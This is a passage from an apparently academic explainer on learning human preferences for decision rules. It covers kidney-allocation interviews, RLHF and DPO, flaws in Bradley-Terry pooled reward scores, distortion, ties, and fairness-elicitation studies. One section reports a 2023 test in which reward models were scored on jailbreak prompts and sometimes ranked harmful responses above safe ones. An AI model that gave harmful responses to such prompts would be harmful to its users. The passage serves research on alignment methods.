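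*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends checking whether answers change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, or when the options are presented in a different order. If the answer changes with the wording, the person may be forming a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper also warns that consistency checks can't detect when people interpret a question differently from one another if each person's interpretation stays the same.

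In the kidney interviews, some participants counted waiting time because they thought whoever had waited longest should come first, and others because long periods on dialysis are harmful. Both groups could give it the same weight in every session but would disagree about a patient who had waited for years without needing dialysis. A model with no feature for dialysis couldn't show why they disagreed.

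### Whether a later answer should replace an earlier one

When someone's answers change, the researcher has to decide which ones the rule should follow. Giving the latest answers more weight makes sense if people learn as they go. The two participants who changed their minds about dependents did so while explaining their reasons, and there is a good case for following their later view if it took account of something they had overlooked.

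But a later answer isn't always more considered. Keswani and colleagues point out that the participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or may have been tired. The last session is the best guide to their preferences unless they were tired, in which case an earlier one is better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, though if participants went back to using more features after a long break, that would suggest tiredness.

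Averaging the two views can also misrepresent the person. Suppose someone first cares only about life years and later only about dependents. In the earlier example with two features, patient A, at (0.8, 0.2), wins under the first view and patient B, at (0.4, 0.9), wins under the second. If the researcher averages the weights, a third patient at (0.7, 0.7) beats both. That might be a fair compromise between two people, but neither of this person's views puts the third patient first.

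The researcher could instead show the participant both answers and ask which one the rule should follow. The volunteer in the food project who had been inconsistent about the size of organisations resolved the inconsistency himself. Asking for reasons also has risks, because the questions can suggest considerations that the participant would otherwise have ignored. When the kidney interviewers asked how participants had decided, many participants instead described the policy they would recommend. This is a problem for a psychologist studying how people choose, but a rule's designer needs to know what policy people would recommend.

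Some participants will look at both of their answers and still be unable to choose between them. If the researcher then fits the model to the latest answer, the model will include a preference that the participant hasn't settled on.

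## How this compares with the preference data used to train language models

Developers also use local comparisons to train chatbots. The case is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the outputs are two responses written by a language model. A rater picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to learn a way of scoring responses, and trains the model to write responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

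### RLHF step by step

The standard procedure, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it, works like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that can already write sensible responses.
2. For each of many prompts, they collect two or more responses.
3. Raters choose the better response in each pair.
4. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. It gives every response a score, and the Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the choices.
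5. They train the language model to write responses with higher scores.

Step 5 includes a penalty to stop the language model from changing too much. Training maximises

average score − λ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance compares how likely the new and the old model are to give each response, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If training finds the exact maximum, the new probability of each response is proportional to

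(old probability) × e^(score/λ).

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model then puts A's score 0.405 above B's. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^4.05, or about 58. A model that produced each response half the time would now produce A 98 per cent of the time. A model that produced A 1 per cent of the time and B the other 99 per cent would now produce A 37 per cent of the time. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into a near-certain choice, but the result also depends on the starting model.

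### Direct preference optimisation

A simpler method skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it under that name, usually shortened to DPO. It uses the formula above in reverse. If a score determines how much a response's probability rises, then the rise also determines the score:

score = λ × log(new probability/old probability) + a constant for the prompt.

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, developers substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The constant cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and the chance of choosing A over B becomes

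h(λ log(A's new/old probability) − λ log(B's new/old probability)).

Developers then adjust the language model itself to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. To reproduce a 60 per cent preference for A with λ at 0.1, the odds of A over B must again rise about 58-fold. DPO saves much computing and engineering, but it makes the same assumptions about people's answers.

According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), many recent methods still collect comparisons, fit a reward or preference model to them and train against that model. But the source of the comparisons has changed. Some developers have raters judge responses against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and developers increasingly use language models as raters.

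### How the data differ from a kidney survey

In a kidney survey, one person may answer 60 questions, and the researcher can fit a model to that person alone. According to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), preference datasets usually don't record which rater gave which answer, and a rater may contribute only one choice. The developer pools all the answers and fits one score. Bradley's two judges of roast pork showed that a pooled score can fail to describe any individual, though Bradley could still separate their answers, which is usually impossible with these datasets.

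The number of possible outputs also differs. Eight types of kidney patient form only 28 pairs, whereas a prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Raters see a tiny sample of these, so the reward model must generalize from their choices to responses, prompts and users that the comparisons didn't cover.

A reward model uses features that have no names. A common design removes a language model's last layer and computes a score from the long list of numbers that the remaining layers produce. A participant in the food project could see how much weight the fitted model gave to driving time and object to it, but a rater can't inspect a reward model in the same way.

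The raters are often not the people affected by the model. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT (*Structured Like a Language Model*, 2022), and their choices shaped a product for a far larger and more varied public.

### What a pooled score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the Bradley-Terry model learns when the data omit something that affects the answers, such as who the rater was. They proved that with unlimited data, and with each response given its own unconstrained score, the scores rank responses by Borda count, which is based on how often a response beats a randomly drawn alternative across all raters.

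They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say the information is a small nuisance to 80 per cent of users, who each lose 1 point, while the other 20 per cent each gain 50. Mentioning the grant gains users an average of 9.2 points, but it loses 80 per cent of comparisons. With λ at 0.1, training would cut the odds of mentioning it by a factor of about a million.

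The pooled score matches average benefit in some cases, for example, when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible if raters disagree mostly through carelessness, but not if some responses matter enormously to a few people.

Like Borda count, the scores also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank response A above both B and C, the other 40 per cent rank it last, and 75 per cent prefer B to C. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 57.5 per cent, so A scores highest. Adding a paraphrase of C, which raters treat just like C, leaves A at 60 per cent but raises B to 63 per cent, so B now scores highest even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

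Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so this problem arises more naturally here than in an election. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. In the example, C and its paraphrase would each count half, and A would return to first place. The developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

Many developers also take a majority vote among the raters before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule to one that counts how many others each response beats by majority. A would win with or without the paraphrase, but a majority of 51 per cent would count as much as unanimity.

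### One score for two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of missing information on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't get the rater's instruction as input.

The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one. On ordinary prompts, they also checked how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which response was more helpful.

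| Training data and method | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 50% |
| Both, with one score per response | 25% | 68% |
| Both, with a range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

The last row shows their remedy, which was to fit a probability distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. A response that does well under one instruction and badly under the other gets a wide distribution, so judging each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution penalises it heavily. The improvement depends on using the bottom 1 per cent. When the researchers used the average of the same distributions, the reward model scored the harmful response higher 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than the standard method.

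These figures come from a 2023 experiment and describe the choices of reward models, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. The experiment illustrates a more general problem, which is that a very helpful but very risky response can get the same middling score as a dull, safe one. Flanigan and Si's model avoids this for a single person by adding up the evidence on each side separately.

### When everyone agrees and the score disagrees

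If every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. Social choice theorists call this requirement *Pareto optimality*, or unanimity, and every standard voting rule meets it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that fitting a Bradley-Terry model can violate this requirement when the score is a weighted sum of features, even if every rater compares every pair.

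Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough to show how it happens. All raters like a warm tone. Two-thirds like long answers and score a response by its warmth plus its length. The other third dislike long answers and score a response by its warmth minus its length.

| Response | Words | Warmth | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 90 | 390 | −210 | 1.353 |
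| B | 200 | 30 | 230 | −170 | 0.966 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 120 | −80 | 0.472 |
| D | 100 | 21 | 121 | −79 | 0.470 |

D is the same length as C and slightly warmer, so every rater prefers D. But the fitted model gives warmth a negative weight and ranks C above D.

The other comparisons cause this mistake. Two-thirds of raters prefer B to C, which the model fits by giving weight to B's extra 100 words. A has 200 more words than C, so if only length mattered, A should beat C by a wider margin than B does. But the margin is the same, because the same two-thirds of raters choose the longer response each time. The model therefore has to lower A's score, and since A is by far the warmest response, it does so by giving warmth a negative weight. The one comparison between C and D is too weak to correct this.

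The Bradley-Terry model would have put D above C if it had fitted a separate score for each response. It failed because the responses share weights, which also lets a reward model score responses that nobody has compared.

The example also violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the learned ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever some choice of weights would make it do so. Two-thirds of raters rank the responses A, B, D, C, and some weights on length and warmth would reproduce that ranking, so the learned ranking should have been the same.

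Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimity, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of fixed width with limits on its weights. Their proofs construct a difficult set of responses for each size of model, so they don't show how often a real reward model violates unanimity.

Better data may help more. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every combination of feature differences evenly and the differences are all the same size. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, but a developer could get closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons, although majority consistency can still fail.

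Another solution is to replace the fitting method. The 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues proposes a rule that fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, provided some set of weights allows it and no unanimous preference is reversed. This rule meets both requirements, but the researchers present it as theory rather than a practical competitor to RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violated both requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on artificial and real data. How to run it efficiently with many responses is still an open question.

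Thousands of raters will rarely agree about anything, but unanimity still matters because a method that can ignore complete agreement may also ignore near-agreement. Hollender and Kraiczy give another reason, which applies when a few written principles guide the comparisons. Each principle then acts as a voter, and it is quite common for one response to be better on all of them, for example by being more helpful, more honest and less harmful. A reward model that scored the worse response higher would be plainly wrong.

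### How far average welfare can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much users could lose on average. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and chooses between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from those benefits. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit from the trained model.

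Suppose 30 per cent of users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from B, while the other 70 per cent get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. If the noise parameter β is 10, the first group almost always chooses A, and the second group chooses B 73 per cent of the time.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all choices | 49% | 51% |
| Average benefit | 0.30 | 0.07 |

B gets the higher score, although A does more than four times as much good on average. The first group cares ten times as much as the second, but its members choose their favourite nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the second group. This chance levels off as preferences get stronger, so choices reflect strength of feeling only up to a point.

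Some of this loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. With β at 10, this is about 5, so the most any method can promise is a fifth of the best average benefit. For RLHF without the penalty on changing the model, the worst case lies between about β and β²/4 when β is large.

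The penalty can make things much worse. Suppose almost every comparison involves a third response, C, which the starting model hardly ever gives. One user in 1,000 gets a benefit of 1 from B and nothing from A or C. Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. If β is 10, A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often than A because one user in 1,000 likes it, so B gets a higher score.

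The penalty keeps the trained model from giving C often, so it must usually give either A or B, and it gives B. The average benefit from B is 0.001, compared with 0.1 from A. If the raters had compared A and B directly, about 73 per cent would have chosen A. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. In their setting, DPO is equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same distortion.

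An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a model whose responses would win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model that training could have produced. It does this without reducing the comparisons to a score for each response. In the example, it compares A with B and so chooses A. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion never exceeds the value given by the formula above, with or without the penalty.

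These are worst-case results, and they don't measure how much users lose from existing chatbots. They also depend on comparing how much different people benefit, which is more contentious than comparing a single person's preferences.

### The cost of forcing a choice between equal responses

Raters often see two responses that are about equally good. If they have to pick one, the reward model may misjudge how strongly people prefer some responses to others. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) works out the effect for raters who follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random when they see a tie.

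In the earlier example of that model, A was twice as strong as B, won 50 per cent of comparisons and tied 30 per cent. Splitting the ties evenly gives A 65 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model then estimates the difference in scores as 0.62 instead of the true 0.69. If raters are less able to notice small differences, with a threshold θ of 5 instead of 2, the estimate falls to 0.39. In general, forced answers make every preference look weaker than it is.

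That depends on undecided raters choosing at random. Undecided participants in the kidney study didn't, and forcing them to choose made slight preferences look strong. It isn't clear which pattern is more common among people who rate chatbots. A rater may well pick at random between two nearly identical answers about running, but may be torn between a frank answer and a cautious one.

Liu and colleagues had no large set of ties from human raters, so they used two language models to find ties in Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One found 847 and the other found 3,553, which is still only about 2 per cent of the dataset. They expected so few ties to make little difference to training on the full dataset, so they trained small models on selections with a higher share of ties. Using the ties clearly helped when the selection contained only ties. When the selection was mixed,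 the benefit depended on which language model had labelled the ties and which one judged the results.

They also tried correcting the scores without tie labels. The corrected DPO won 56 per cent of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one language model and 54 per cent according to the other. This is a modest gain, and no people judged the comparisons.

### What a second answer from each rater would add

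A developer could learn much more by asking each rater two questions and recording which answers came from the same person. For example, half the people in one population might always prefer formal responses and half always prefer casual ones, while people in another population have no preference and pick at random. If each person compares one formal response with one casual response, the answers split evenly in both populations. If each person makes two such comparisons, everyone in the first population picks the same style both times, but only half the people in the second do.

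The 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit, but not to learn how unequally the benefits are spread. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences in the population. One comparison is also enough for this if people say whether their preference is strong.

The result about averages looks more hopeful than that of Gölz and colleagues because it assumes more. It assumes that a known list of numbers describes each response's features, that each person weighs those numbers in a fixed way, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size. It also assumes that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. If any of these assumptions fails, one comparison may not be enough even for the average.

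Still, developers could easily follow the practical advice by recording an anonymous code for each rater and asking how strong each preference is, as some datasets already do. Halpern and colleagues mention other sources of information, such as asking raters to choose the best of three responses or recording how long they take. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as an open problem which kinds of feedback are enough to identify a good collective outcome when people disagree.

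None of these additions deals with priorities about the whole rule. Flanigan and Si point out that Ge and colleagues study inequality in how people benefit from one response. A rater can judge that response without knowing what the model does elsewhere.

### Wishes about a model's whole behaviour

Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as accuracy, clarity and an answer to the question, concerns one response at a time. Other preferences concern patterns across prompts, and these are inseparable in the same way as a preference for treating two patients equally.

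Suppose one user asks a model for a persuasive essay in favour of a tax cut and another asks for one against it. The model can write each essay or decline. A rater who wants the model to be politically even-handed would accept two essays or two refusals, but can't judge the response to the first request without knowing the response to the second.

Suppose every rater gives even-handedness a weight of 0.9 and helping their own side a weight of 0.1, the same weights as in the earlier example of equality and family. If the evidence for even-handedness cancels out as it did there, each rater favours their own side 62 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of raters support the tax cut, about 52 per cent of all choices favour writing the essay for it, and the same share favour declining to write the one against it.

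That lean is tiny, but training amplifies it. If the model started from even odds and λ were 0.1, it would write the essay in favour 73 per cent of the time and the essay against 27 per cent. The model ends up favouring one side even though every rater cared far more about even-handedness than about their own side.

Consistency in refusals raises the same problem. Someone may think that a chatbot should either answer a borderline medical question for everyone or refuse everyone, whatever their language or wording. If a written guideline tells the model to answer such questions, raters can check each response against it without thinking about the others. But then whoever wrote the guideline has decided the overall pattern, and the raters are only applying it.

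Variety is harder to write into a guideline for single responses. If a thousand people ask for a short story, they may not all want versions of the same plot. A rater who compares two stories can say which is better, but not how often the model should tell each one. Halpern and colleagues describe how strong training can concentrate a model on a few high-scoring responses, even when the scores would support a wider range.

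Flanigan and Si treat language models as decision rules, with prompts as cases and responses as outputs. They argue that their results are relevant to language models because the results concern what local comparisons can reveal, however complicated the rule is. But they used simpler tasks in their examples and simulations, and did not test language models.

A language model also differs from a table of separate decisions because training on one prompt affects its responses to others. This could make the model more consistent than the raters' answers, or spread a political lean to topics the raters never saw. Researchers could adapt the hiring experiments to test how much raters' wishes about the whole pattern of responses matter. One group would judge the responses to each tax request separately, and another would see both requests and choose the two responses together.

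## Asking about whole rules, outcomes and stated priorities

A rater who chooses two responses together can judge a small part of a rule's overall pattern. Other methods show people the results of a whole rule, ask them which people the rule should treat alike, or ask them to state their priorities in words. Economists have asked such questions for decades. According to *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), experiments in which people judge whole divisions of resources go back at least to Yaari and Bar-Hillel in 1984.

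| Method | What people answer | What a program or researcher gets | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric elicitation | Which of two classifiers makes the better trade-off between errors? | The relative weight of each kind of error | 10 people |
| Comparing policies | Which of two policies has the better outcomes? | Weights on the outcomes | 193 people |
| Judging discrimination | Which of two algorithms is more discriminatory? | The closest definition of fairness | 200 people in the main study |
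| Pairing people | Should these two people get the same prediction? | Constraints on a classifier | 43 people |
| Stating priorities | What should the rule do, and why? | Weights on the stated priorities | None |
| Stating a dislike of inequality | How much does inequality matter to you? | A new objective for dividing resources | None |
| Voting on principles | Do you support this principle? | A list of principles | Members of the public |

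### Comparing classifiers by their errors

A classifier is a decision rule that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "high risk" or "low risk" of cancer. In this example, it can make two kinds of error, missed cancers and false alarms. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find out how much each kind matters to someone such as a doctor. The doctor compares the error counts of two classifiers, and a program uses the answers to choose the next pair.

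Suppose a program estimates each patient's chance of having cancer, and the classifier flags everyone above some threshold. If the doctor thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold is 20 per cent, because the expected harm is then the same whether the patient is left unflagged (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) or flagged (0.8 × 1 = 0.8). We can therefore use the doctor's favourite threshold to work out the relative weights they give the two errors.

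Here is an example with 1,600 patients whose chances of cancer are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Cost to this doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 25% | 50 | 450 | 650 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 450 | 50 | 1,850 |
| 100% | 800 | 0 | 3,200 |

The doctor sees only the two kinds of error, and prefers the 25 per cent threshold to both 0 and 50 per cent. As the threshold increases, the weighted total of errors falls to a single lowest point and then rises, so the best threshold lies between 0 and 50 per cent. The program divides that range into four and asks again. After five rounds and 13 questions, it has narrowed the range to 18.8 to 21.9 per cent. The midpoint implies that a missed cancer counts 3.9 times as much as a false alarm.

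Each round halves the range, so a more precise answer takes few extra questions, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. But the later questions are hard to answer because the options are nearly tied. In the last question of this example, the doctor compares 33 missed cancers and 508 false alarms with 28 missed cancers and 528 false alarms. The first option has five more missed cancers and 20 fewer false alarms, which this doctor considers exactly as bad as the second. The method still works when some near-ties are answered wrongly, but the result is less precise.

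A weighted count of errors is a perfectly separable priority, because each missed cancer adds the same cost whatever happens to other patients. In principle, then, local comparisons could reveal it too. Showing totals matters more for a measure such as F1, which data scientists often use to score classifiers:

F1 = 2 × (patients correctly flagged) ÷ (patients flagged + patients with cancer).

Flagging one more patient, whose chance of cancer is p, adds an expected 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score only if 2p is higher than the current score. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of cancer should be flagged if F1 is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. Judging classifiers by F1 is therefore an inseparable priority, because whether to flag one patient depends on how the classifier does on the others.

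Hiranandani and colleagues extend their method to ratios like this by searching for both the best and the worst classifier, then looking for a measure that fits both. In simulations, the measure the method found was usually close to a multiple of the true one, but its weights could be far off. In one test on real data, the method returned weights of 0.16 and 0.84 on correct positive and negative predictions, when the true weights were 0.60 and 0.40.

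The answers in all those tests were simulated. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to try the method on people, in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten participants aged 25 to 28, half of whom had no knowledge of machine learning, compared breast cancer classifiers until the range of possible thresholds was narrower than 5 percentage points. According to *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), each halving of the range needs at most three questions, so this would take no more than 15.

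The fitted weights implied that a missed cancer was from 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the participant. The weights correctly predicted an average of 91 per cent of each person's answers to 15 further comparisons. Ali and colleagues caution that they had no other method to compare this result with. The further comparisons were random, so many may have been easy to predict.

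In interviews afterwards, every participant said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it easier to compare two classifiers, but still had trouble reading the statistics. They were uncomfortable with some of the practice questions and wanted to see rates as well as counts. For example, a classifier that correctly flags 8 patients out of 100 has found 80 per cent of the cancers if ten patients have cancer, but only 16 per cent if fifty do.

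### Comparing policies by their outcomes

Error counts leave out a lot that people may care about, such as how a policy treats different age groups. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked 193 online workers to compare policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each policy scored patients by age and waiting time, and gave beds to those with the highest scores. The researchers used British data to simulate what 25 such policies would have done between April and July 2020.

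Participants saw 14 figures for each policy: life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the survival rate and chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The program also used two measures of how uneven the results were across ages, which participants didn't see because they are hard to interpret. It modeled each person's score for a policy as a weighted sum of all 16 numbers.

Wanting similar results for all ages is an inseparable priority, but it causes no difficulty here because participants judge whole policies.

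The program chose its questions by a "robust" method, which is meant to guarantee a good recommendation even if the person's weights are the least favourable ones that fit their answers. Suppose there are three policies and only two outcomes matter.

| Policy | Lives saved | Evenness across ages | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

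Before any questions, the method recommends B because B scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, although it isn't the best policy under any set of weights. If the person compares A with C and chooses A, lives saved must have a weight of at least one half, so A is sure to score at least 0.6. If they choose C, C is sure to score at least 0.6. Comparing A with B would guarantee a score of 0.7 if they chose B, but only 0.5 if they chose A. The robust method ranks questions by their least helpful answer, so it selects the comparison between A and C.

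The real version also allowed for some inconsistent answers and let people say they were indifferent. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, and half started with each set. The program recommended a policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the other. Another 38 were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of questions led to the same policy.

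This shows that well-chosen questions about policies work better than random ones. The study didn't test whether either policy was the participant's favourite of the 25, or whether comparing policies works better than comparing patients. Participants took an average of only six and a half minutes over the whole questionnaire, which is less than 20 seconds for each pair of policies, so they can hardly have weighed all 28 figures every time.

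A list of outcomes, like a list of patient features, can leave out something important. The simulation grouped patients only by age because the researchers had no data on outcomes by both age and race. A participant who cared about racial equality had no way to express that concern. Johnston and colleagues suggest first asking people which outcomes the comparison should include.

Researchers are adapting these questions to other settings. The USC Center for AI in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* describes a similar method for policymakers who allocate housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making Through Comparative Feedback* studies comparisons between policies when each decision can change later situations, as each donation did in the Pittsburgh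 food project.

### Which definition of fairness people's choices match

Johnston and colleagues chose the measure of evenness themselves. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which measure of fairness people use. Participants saw ten imaginary people of different races and genders, along with two algorithms' predictions about each person and the true outcome, and then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. One group of 100 online workers judged predictions of crime, and another 100 judged predictions of skin cancer.

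The researchers considered four definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires an algorithm to give the same share of positive predictions in each group. The other three require the groups to have equal rates of some kind of error, such as the *false negative rate*, which is the share of reoffenders who the algorithm predicted would not reoffend.

These definitions can disagree. Suppose four of five men and one of five women go on to reoffend. Both algorithms below make three mistakes.

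| | Men flagged | Women flagged | Male reoffenders missed | Female reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Algorithm 2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

Algorithm 2 is more discriminatory under demographic parity because it flags more men than women, but algorithm 1 is more discriminatory under equality of false negative rates because all the reoffenders it misses are men.

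A program chose each question to separate the definitions of fairness that still fitted the participant's answers. In simulations, 20 questions chosen this way were enough to identify a definition, while random questions took at least 600. Demographic parity clearly matched the answers of 80 per cent of participants for crime and 73 per cent for cancer. No other definition matched more than 4 per cent, and the remaining participants had no clear match.

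Srivastava and colleagues had expected people to care about equal error rates. One possible reason they didn't is that demographic parity is the easiest definition to check by eye, since it ignores what happened. To test this, the researchers showed another 20 people in each scenario all four measures, already calculated. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario. These groups are small, but the cancer result suggests that some people's choices depended on which figures were easy to see.

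Other studies have reached different conclusions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes one in which people thought a calibrated model was the fairest. (In a calibrated model, about 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk do reoffend, for example.)

These results matter here because demographic parity concerns the overall pattern of decisions. People evidently notice that pattern when they can see ten decisions at once. But asking which algorithm is more discriminatory tells them to look for differences between groups, so the answers don't show how much those differences matter to them compared with accuracy. For that, Srivastava and colleagues had people choose between three algorithms:

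- one that was 94 per cent accurate overall, but 99 per cent for men and 89 per cent for women
- one that was 91 per cent accurate overall, with a gap of only 2 points
- one that was 86 per cent accurate for both

People gave accuracy more weight when the predictions concerned skin cancer or jail time than when they concerned flu or bail. A researcher therefore can't assume that the weight someone gives to equality in one setting applies in another.

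### Saying who should be treated alike

What someone means by fairness may not match any of these definitions. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) avoids definitions by asking participants about pairs of people. A participant can say that the classifier must treat the two people the same, that it must treat the first at least as well as the second or vice versa, or that there is no constraint.

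Kidney surveys use local comparisons, in which respondents choose which of two patients should get the kidney in a single case. Jung and colleagues' question looks similar, but it is about how the outputs in two separate cases should be related. Researchers need this information to learn about equal treatment.

A program then looks for the most accurate classifier that respects the constraints. If a participant says that two defendants should be treated the same, the classifier's probability of predicting that they will reoffend can differ between them by at most γ, a setting that controls how strict the constraints are. At γ = 0 the probabilities must be equal, and at γ = 1 the constraint has no effect.

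Suppose that the first defendant reoffends and the second doesn't. With γ at 0.3, the classifier could predict reoffending with a probability of 65 per cent for the first and 35 per cent for the second. It would then make an average of 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 mistakes about the two. In general, the average for such a pair can't be lower than 1 − γ, so stricter equality limits how accurate the classifier can be.

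Jung and colleagues tested a simpler version with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and said whether the two should receive the same prediction. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They asked for the same prediction in 1,432 pairs, about 33 per student.

The classifier could become much fairer by some students' own standards with only a slight loss of accuracy, while for other students almost every gain in fairness required a large loss of accuracy. Students who asked for more constraints generally got a less accurate classifier, but the number of constraints was only part of the reason. Among students who named about 16 constraints, their classifiers' error rates still varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

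The researchers also combined all the students' constraints. The classifier could be as accurate as one with no constraints if the average constraint was violated by about 25 per cent, so a minority of the constraints caused most of the difficulty. But a program that drops whichever constraints reduce accuracy the most may be dropping those someone cares about most. The students couldn't take this loss of accuracy into account because they never saw it. A useful follow-up would show each student several classifiers, from the most accurate to the most equal by that student's standard, and ask which they would choose.

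Jung and colleagues stress that the students were not people whom such predictions affect, so the results are no basis for changing policy.

### Putting priorities into words

The methods so far leave people to express a priority through their choices. Flanigan and Si suggest asking for it directly. They call their proposal *priority-aware learning*, and it works like this:

1. The participant describes in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave.
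2. The researcher turns each priority into a formula that scores whole rules.
3. The participant answers comparisons and explains the answers. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the program adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers.
4. The program finds the weights on the priorities that best fit all the answers.

The difference is clear in the earlier example of a participant who wants recipient a to get 60 per cent of two goods but is related to recipient b. The participant chose a when asked about either good, so under a score-based model, a should get both. If the researcher knows both priorities but not their weights, the 60 per cent target has an unknown weight w and family has weight 1 − w. For a participant who averages over the background rules, the target provides 0.20w of evidence for a, and family provides 0.50(1 − w) for b.

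If we ignore noise, an answer of "a" means that 0.20w is greater than 0.50(1 − w), so w is above 0.71. For every such weight, the best rule gives each recipient one good, so a single answer is enough to find it. If the participant goes by the largest gain instead of the average, the answer shows only that w is above 0.56, but the best rule is the same.

This works because the answers contain some evidence of the 60 per cent target. They contain no evidence of a perfectly inseparable priority, so the researcher also has to ask a rule-level question. The researcher could ask a participant who cares about equality and about a relative, "Should your relative get both goods, or should each person get one?" With the scoring used earlier, the answer would show whether the participant gives family a weight above or below two-thirds.

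Turning words into formulas is the step most likely to go wrong. Suppose a participant says that a disadvantaged group should get its fair share of 100 kidneys. If the group makes up 30 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of the waiting list, the target could be 30 kidneys or 50. A program that uses the wrong target may fit the participant's answers reasonably well and still produce a rule they would reject.

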